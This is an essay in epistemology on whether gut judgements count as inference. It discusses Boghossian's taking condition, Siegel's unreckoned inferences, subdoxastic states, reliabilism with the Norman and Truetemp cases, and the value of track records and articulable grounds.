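In *What is inference?* (2012), the philosopher Paul Boghossian describes waking up, remembering that it rained last night, and concluding that the streets are wet. This takes hardly any attention, but he counts it as something he does. His *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018) contrasts such inferences with the habit of a depressive who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", goes on to think that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second because of what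 it is about, but the man doesn't treat his fun as evidence of suffering.

Boghossian explains the difference with what philosophers call the taking condition. To infer something, a person must take the premises to support the conclusion, and must draw the conclusion for that reason. The man who remembers the rain can say "It rained, so the streets are wet," but the depressive would not connect his thoughts with "so", because he does not take one to support the other.

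The condition threatens to make inference impossible, for a reason that Lewis Carroll gave in 1895 in a dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. Carroll used an example from geometry, but the rain will do:

1. The tortoise accepts that it rained last night, and that if it rained last night, the streets are wet. He has not yet accepted that the streets are wet, and challenges Achilles to make him.
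2. Achilles says that if those two claims are true, the streets must be wet. The tortoise agrees, and has him write this down as a third premise.
3. The tortoise asks why he should accept the conclusion on the strength of all three. Achilles has to add a fourth premise, that if the first three are true, the streets must be wet.
4. The tortoise accepts every premise that Achilles adds, and they never reach the conclusion.

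If taking the premises to support the conclusion is one more belief to reason from, then everyone who infers is in the position of Lewis Carroll's tortoise. They need a further belief that the enlarged set of premises supports the conclusion, then another, and so never reach the conclusion. Ryle's regress about rules works the same way, because if acting intelligently required first consulting a rule, consulting that rule intelligently would require consulting another.

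Boghossian once thought this problem could not be solved but now thinks he can answer it. In basic cases, he says, people don't have to infer that the premises support the conclusion, because they have a "vivid intellectual impression" of that support. They also don't need a further inference to get from this impression to the conclusion. Similarly, a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to her left simply hits one when it does. The comparison shows that a general attitude can guide someone directly, but it also makes it look less necessary to take the premises to support the conclusion. If the player can go directly from her intention to the backhand, perhaps a thinker can go directly from the belief that it rained to the belief that the streets are wet.

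Boghossian keeps the condition because of responsibility. People criticise each other for jumping to conclusions but not for poor digestion, so he thinks that inference must be under a person's control. This excludes computers, other animals and the workings of the visual system, which Helmholtz had counted as inference. A piping plover lures predators from its nest by pretending to have a broken wing, and stops doing this for an animal that has proved harmless. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith calls this reasoning, because the bird combines what it sees with what it has stored. Boghossian doubts that the bird could have done otherwise.

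Most everyday inferences involve no conscious thought about whether the premises support the conclusion, so Boghossian says that people tacitly take the premises to support it. He compares this to someone unlocking a phone while thinking about something else. She follows steps she once learned explicitly, and tries to recall them if the phone doesn't respond. Klein's commander who sent his hose crew in through the house fits this description, because he could state his reasons when asked. A nurse who can offer only "look of the baby" as her reason fits it badly, since she has no rule to recall.

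### Concluding something without knowing from what

Susanna Siegel, in *Inference without Reckoning*, argues that people often make inferences without being able to find out what they are responding to. In one of her examples, a customer in a post office queue is struck by the thought that the clerk is kind. The customer is responding to the clerk's friendly manner, tone of voice, expressions and way of handling the packages, but couldn't say what prompted the thought. In another, a woman who normally eats three slices of pepperoni pizza stops after one and decides that it is yucky. The pizza tastes very salty, looks greasy and reminds her of someone she dislikes who loves pepperoni, and she has suddenly felt the force of arguments against eating meat. She isn't consciously thinking about any of this.

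Siegel counts both as inferences because each conclusion is only as good as what it is based on. An enemy's fondness for pepperoni is a poor reason to avoid it, though the moral arguments may be good reasons. The woman's verdict would also be weaker if the next bites were less salty and what looked like grease was glare from the lights.

A defender of the taking condition might say that the customer takes the cues to show kindness without being aware of it. Siegel replies that this thought would have to be either vague or specific. If the thought is only that something about the clerk shows kindness, it did not produce the judgement, because the customer was responding to a particular tone and manner. If the thought is that this tone and manner show kindness, but the customer can never become aware of thinking so, it is hard to say what the thought adds to her response to them.

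Siegel concludes that inference is a distinctive kind of response to information, and that it does not require a separate judgement that the information supports the conclusion. She does not claim to have analysed it fully. Someone who notices the sky getting dark may remember to buy light bulbs merely because she associates darkness with light, and that is not an inference. Someone who has searched three rooms for a passport may conclude from the search that it isn't in the house, or the thought may just occur to them afterwards. An observer would see no difference between the two cases, and Siegel doubts that anyone can explain the difference in other psychological terms. A researcher could at least change the information and see whether the belief changed with it.

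Other philosophers have kept the taking condition but made it easier to meet. In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum propose that inference is at its core a step from one sentence-like mental representation to another, guided by a rule built into the mind. They argue that anyone who makes such a step implicitly takes the premises to support the conclusion. *What Is It to Follow a Rule?* combines a similar built-in mechanism with a shared practice of inferring, also to avoid the regress. The tortoise cannot ask for another premise, because the rule is not a premise. But a built-in rule gives the nurse nothing to report. It also isn't obviously under her control, and control was Boghossian's reason for wanting the condition.

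### Information that the rest of the mind cannot use

Even if a hidden process is inference, the person may not believe its premises. *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (Stich, 1978) discusses experiments in which E. H. Hess showed men two almost identical photographs of a woman, one of them retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men found her more attractive in the retouched one but could not say why, and most could not find any difference between the pictures. Something in their minds must have registered the size of the pupils. Stich calls such states subdoxastic, or below the level of belief. People can normally report what they believe and combine one belief with almost any other to reach new conclusions, but they can do neither with most subdoxastic states.

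His clearest example concerns grammar. Suppose the part of a woman's mind that processes speech stores a certain grammatical rule, and she believes that if the rule holds, Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If she also came to believe that the rule holds, as a linguist might, she would conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. If the rule is merely stored, she will still follow it when she talks but conclude nothing about Chomsky.

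The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that every stage of perception is inference, and that even the stimulation of the retina is therefore a belief. Stich agrees that these processes may well be inference, if research shows that they work like ordinary reasoning, but he rejects the assumption that only beliefs can take part in inference.

Some of the cues behind gut judgements seem to be unavailable to the rest of the mind in this way, and others do not. Ball-catchers misdescribed the movement of their gaze even while attending to it, whereas chick sexers could say that a male's bead was round. This affects how rational a judgement can be, because a person can't correct for a cue that the rest of her mind can't use. Suppose new lamps on a hospital ward make every baby look grey. A nurse who knows she judges by colour can allow for the lamps. But if colour affects her as pupil size affected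 Hess's subjects, she may know about the lamps and still feel alarmed.

Information can also have one of the two marks of belief without the other. A post on the Brains Blog, also called *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes an imaginary person who can consciously call up the grammatical rule, and believes that it would prove Chomsky mistaken, but is not disposed to conclude that he is. She surely ought to conclude this, whereas nobody would criticise a speaker for failing to do so if she could not bring the rule to mind. This suggests that being able to bring information to mind matters more to a person's rationality than how well it is connected to her other beliefs.

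### Jill and the angry face

In *(Ir)rational perception* (2017), Siegel raises a puzzle about Jill, who fears, for no good reason, that Jack is angry with her. When she sees him, her fear makes his neutral face look angry. It may seem reasonable for her to believe what she sees, since she doesn't know that her fear has affected it. But then she can treat his apparent anger as confirming the fear that produced it.

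In *Weakening the power of experience*, Siegel considers why Jill's experience might give her less reason than usual to believe her eyes. The influence of Jill's fear might give her a reason to distrust the experience, but it is hard to see how it could while she is unaware of that influence. Siegel thinks the experience itself can be irrational. According to a review of her book *The Rationality of Perception*, she argues that experiences can result from inference and that this can make them better or worse, as it can with beliefs. The way Jack looks angry to Jill would then be like a conclusion she had drawn from an unreasonable premise.

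Boghossian would object that nobody holds people responsible for what their visual systems do. Jill can't choose how a face looks to her, though she may have some control over her fear. It is also unclear whether fear can change how a face looks. The psychologists Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl argued in 2016 that no experiment had convincingly shown beliefs or desires changing what people see, as opposed to what they judge or remember. If they are right, people like Jill may see a neutral face and hastily judge it angry, which is a more familiar kind of irrationality.

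### Intuitions as seemings

Some philosophers deny that an intuition has to be the conclusion of anything. George Bealer described it as a seeming, in which a claim strikes a person as true much as a stick half under water looks bent. A seeming can survive disbelief. It still seemed to Bealer that for any condition there is a set of all the things that meet it, though he knew that this leads to a contradiction. (The set of all sets that do not contain themselves would contain itself if and only if it did not.)

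Elijah Chudnoff adds that people who intuit a claim seem to be aware of what makes it true. For example, anyone who pictures a flat shape with a dent in its outline can see that a straight line across the dent would make the area larger and the outline shorter. Michael Huemer holds that if something seems true to a person, she has at least some justification for believing it, unless she has grounds for doubt. By this principle, if a baby seems ill to a nurse, she already has some reason to believe that it is ill, whatever produced the impression.

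Huemer's principle gives Jill just as much justification. Peter Markie gave a clearer example, in which two prospectors look at a nugget in a pan and it seems to both of them to be gold. One has learned to recognise gold, and the other badly wants to find some. If their impressions are equally strong and neither has grounds for doubt, the principle gives them equal justification. But the first prospector's impression is clearly better evidence of gold, even if, as Huemer can insist, each would be unreasonable to ignore how things seem to him. What produced an impression therefore matters even when the person cannot tell what it was.

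### Norman and Truetemp

Alvin Goldman's theory, reliabilism, holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not the believer knows this. The trained prospector's beliefs are therefore justified, as are a professional chick sexer's. The hopeful prospector's are not, and most people's judgements of strangers' honesty also fail on any sensible standard of reliability. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting an intuition are in effect a way to estimate reliability when nobody has measured it.

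Laurence BonJour objected in 1980 with the story of Norman, who is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects. Norman has no evidence for or against the existence of clairvoyance or his having it. One day he comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City, though he has no evidence about where the President is. BonJour held that Norman is irrational and irresponsible to accept the belief, because as far as Norman can tell, it is no better than a stray hunch.

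In Keith Lehrer's thought experiment, a surgeon implants a device in Mr Truetemp's head without his knowledge. The device senses the temperature and makes him think of the correct figure. He is slightly puzzled that he thinks so much about the temperature, but he never checks a thermometer. When he accepts that it is 104 degrees, he is right, but Lehrer says he does not know that it is 104 degrees.

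Goldman shared the feeling that people who rely on clairvoyance or implants lack knowledge, but he explained it away. He proposed that we judge a belief by comparing how it was formed with familiar good and bad methods, such as clear eyesight and wishful thinking. We disapprove of clairvoyance and implants because they match none of the good methods, though he held that those methods are good only because they are reliable. Jennifer Nagel replies in *Knowledge and Reliability* (2012) that a failure to match anything should leave us with no opinion, not with a definite sense that something is wrong.

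Nagel points out that Lehrer's story has two stages, in which a thought about the temperature comes to Truetemp and he then accepts it without reflection. People deal with routine thoughts automatically, but a strange one normally makes them stop and ask where it came from. Anyone who asks, finds no answer and accepts the thought anyway is using a method that generally leads to mistakes. A reliabilist can therefore agree that Truetemp's belief is unjustified, because the second stage is unreliable even though the device is reliable. Lehrer could answer that the surgeon made Truetemp accept only temperature thoughts blindly, and these are always correct. Nagel thinks readers find it hard to judge such a mind fairly because they slip back into picturing an ordinary, self-conscious person.

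Other critics attack the standard that BonJour applied. Zalabardo argues in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem* that it depends on a highly questionable idea of rationality and responsibility. Wallis argues in *Internalism and Irrationality* that it wrongly treats a person's point of view as easy to separate from their psychological processes. A nurse's sense of how a healthy baby looks, for example, is part of both.

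Whoever is right about Norman, the nurse's judgement is easier to defend than his. It is normal for her to worry about a baby. She knows that she has spent years looking at sick and healthy babies, and that other nurses' worries have often proved right. She cannot list her cues, but unlike Norman, she has reasons for thinking that she would notice if something were wrong.

### The sexer and the person who trusts him

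The philosopher Robert Brandom tells a more extreme version of the chick sexers' story than the true one. In his version, the sexers have no idea how they tell male chicks from female ones, and they believe they go by sight when they really go by smell.

Brandom allows that such a sexer can know that a chick is male. But he points out that an observer who calls the sexer reliable is prepared to make an inference:

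1. The sexer says that this chick is male.
2. He is nearly always right about chicks.
3. So this chick is very probably male.

An observer who knows that a chicken sexer is reliable has a reason to believe that a chick is male when the sexer says so, and can state that reason. The sexer may lack this reason if he doesn't know how reliable he is. Brandom concludes that reliability cannot replace reasons altogether, because people rely on reasons when they credit someone with reliability.

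He also argued that how reliable someone is depends on which cases we count. Suppose a sexer is right about 99% of ordinary chicks but only half of a rare type that makes up one chick in a hundred. When he picks up a chick of the rare type, his reliability is 98.5% if we count all chicks and 50% if we count only that type. Zalabardo (2017), in *Inferentialism and knowledge*, replies that this problem does not undermine an account of knowledge based on conditional probabilities, such as how likely the sexer is to call a chick male if it is male. But a buyer still has to choose a figure. She should use 50% if she can recognise the rare type, and otherwise 98.5% is the best figure she has.

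### What a track record adds

The sexer can acquire the observer's reason by checking his own verdicts. A nurse can do the same. Suppose she writes down every worry before the laboratory results come back, and finds that 12 of the last 40 babies she worried about had an infection. When she next worries about a baby, the chance that it is infected is about three in ten, rather than the usual one in 400. The baby probably isn't infected, so she should not conclude that it is, but she has an excellent reason to call a doctor and can explain that reason to the doctor.

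This reasoning meets Boghossian's condition, because the nurse takes her record to support her conclusion. It should satisfy BonJour too, since she now has the reason herself. Truetemp could escape Lehrer's verdict in the same way, by comparing twenty of his temperature thoughts with a thermometer. He still wouldn't know that he had a device in his head, and the nurse couldn't say whether she goes by colour or movement.

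The check has to be independent of the judgement. Someone who counts a hunch as correct because it still feels correct has not checked it. The physician who carried typhoid from patient to patient had an impressive record of predicting the disease because he was spreading it.

### Reasoning, magic and appetite again

On Boghossian's account, fairly few gut judgements are hidden reasoning. A commander who can recover his reasons may have been reasoning, but a chick sexer who glances at a bead probably was not. On Siegel's account, a great many are, including some very bad ones, because a person who dislikes a stranger's accent and concludes that the stranger is dishonest has also made an inference. Showing that a judgement is hidden reasoning therefore does not show that it is good. A reliabilist would add that a judgement made without reasoning is no worse for that, as long as the process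 behind it usually gets things right.

Norman has the kind of gift that the magical view describes. If a god told soothsayers the truth, a reliabilist would have to call their beliefs justified, while BonJour would want them to have some evidence of the gift first. A record of correct prophecies would be such evidence, even if nobody could explain where the prophecies came from. The magical view is mistaken when it treats the mysteriousness of a source as a reason to trust it.

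Siegel's pizza example makes the appetite view harder to separate from the hidden-reasoning view. The verdict "yucky" rests partly on a moral argument, even though it sounds like pure appetite. She also holds that anger or amusement can be fitting or unfitting even when people cannot say what provoked it, which agrees with Railton's account of feelings that learn. On the seemings view, a card player's unease about a deck differs from hunger because the unease presents something as true.

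### What hidden grounds cost

A justified judgement may still be less useful to other people if the judge cannot state the grounds for it. If a nurse tells a doctor that a baby is pale and moving less, he can look for himself, or mention that the baby has just had a sedative. If she says only that she is worried, he can ask how often she is right, but he cannot examine the grounds for this particular worry. If two nurses with equally good records disagree about a baby and neither can give reasons, they have no grounds to compare.

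American police must similarly be able to give reasons for a search. In 1963 Martin McFadden, a Cleveland policeman of 39 years, noticed two men on a street corner but could not say exactly what had drawn his eye to them. He then watched them walk past the same shop window and peer in, about a dozen times in all. He suspected they were planning a robbery, searched them and found two guns. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld the search but held that an officer must be able to point to "specific and articulable facts", and that a hunch is not enough. McFadden's first impression may have been as skilled as any nurse's, but if he had acted on it alone, nobody could have told it from a dislike of the men's appearance.

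People can be accountable for a judgement even if they did not control how they reached it. Mark Richard, whom Boghossian quotes, imagines that a light won't go on after he changes the bulb, and that he finds himself thinking he probably pulled out a wire. He is not aware of any reasoning, but he can keep the belief, check it or drop it. Boghossian objects that this makes him responsible only for the result, not the reasoning. Responsibility for the result may be enough for a hunch. We can't criticise a nurse for having a worry, but we can criticise a nurse who ignores it or treats it as a certainty.

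Hidden grounds also make bias hard to detect. Jill cannot discover by looking at Jack that her fear has changed how he looks to her, and even a good track record may conceal a bias. Suppose a manager guesses which of 100 new employees will do well, and is right about 90. He is right about 76 of the 80 from his own town but only 14 of the 20 from elsewhere, so his error rate is 5% for the first group and 30% for the second. Anyone with the records could find this difference, but only if they thought to compare employees by town. If he had said at the start that he trusts people with a local accent, somebody could have objected then.

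But like the people Nisbett and Wilson studied, he might have named something else, such as enthusiasm. Colleagues could then dispute whether enthusiasm is a good sign, but they would still need the records to find out about the accent.

A good track record does not show whether a person's judgements will stay reliable when conditions change. Suppose a year of checking against thermometers has given Truetemp good reason to trust his thoughts about the temperature. In winter he puts on a woollen hat. The sensor on his scalp now measures the air under the wool, so he thinks that it is 80 degrees outside when it is freezing. His shivering may make him suspicious, but he won't know what has gone wrong. If he knew about the sensor, he would realise that the hat was causing the error and take it off.
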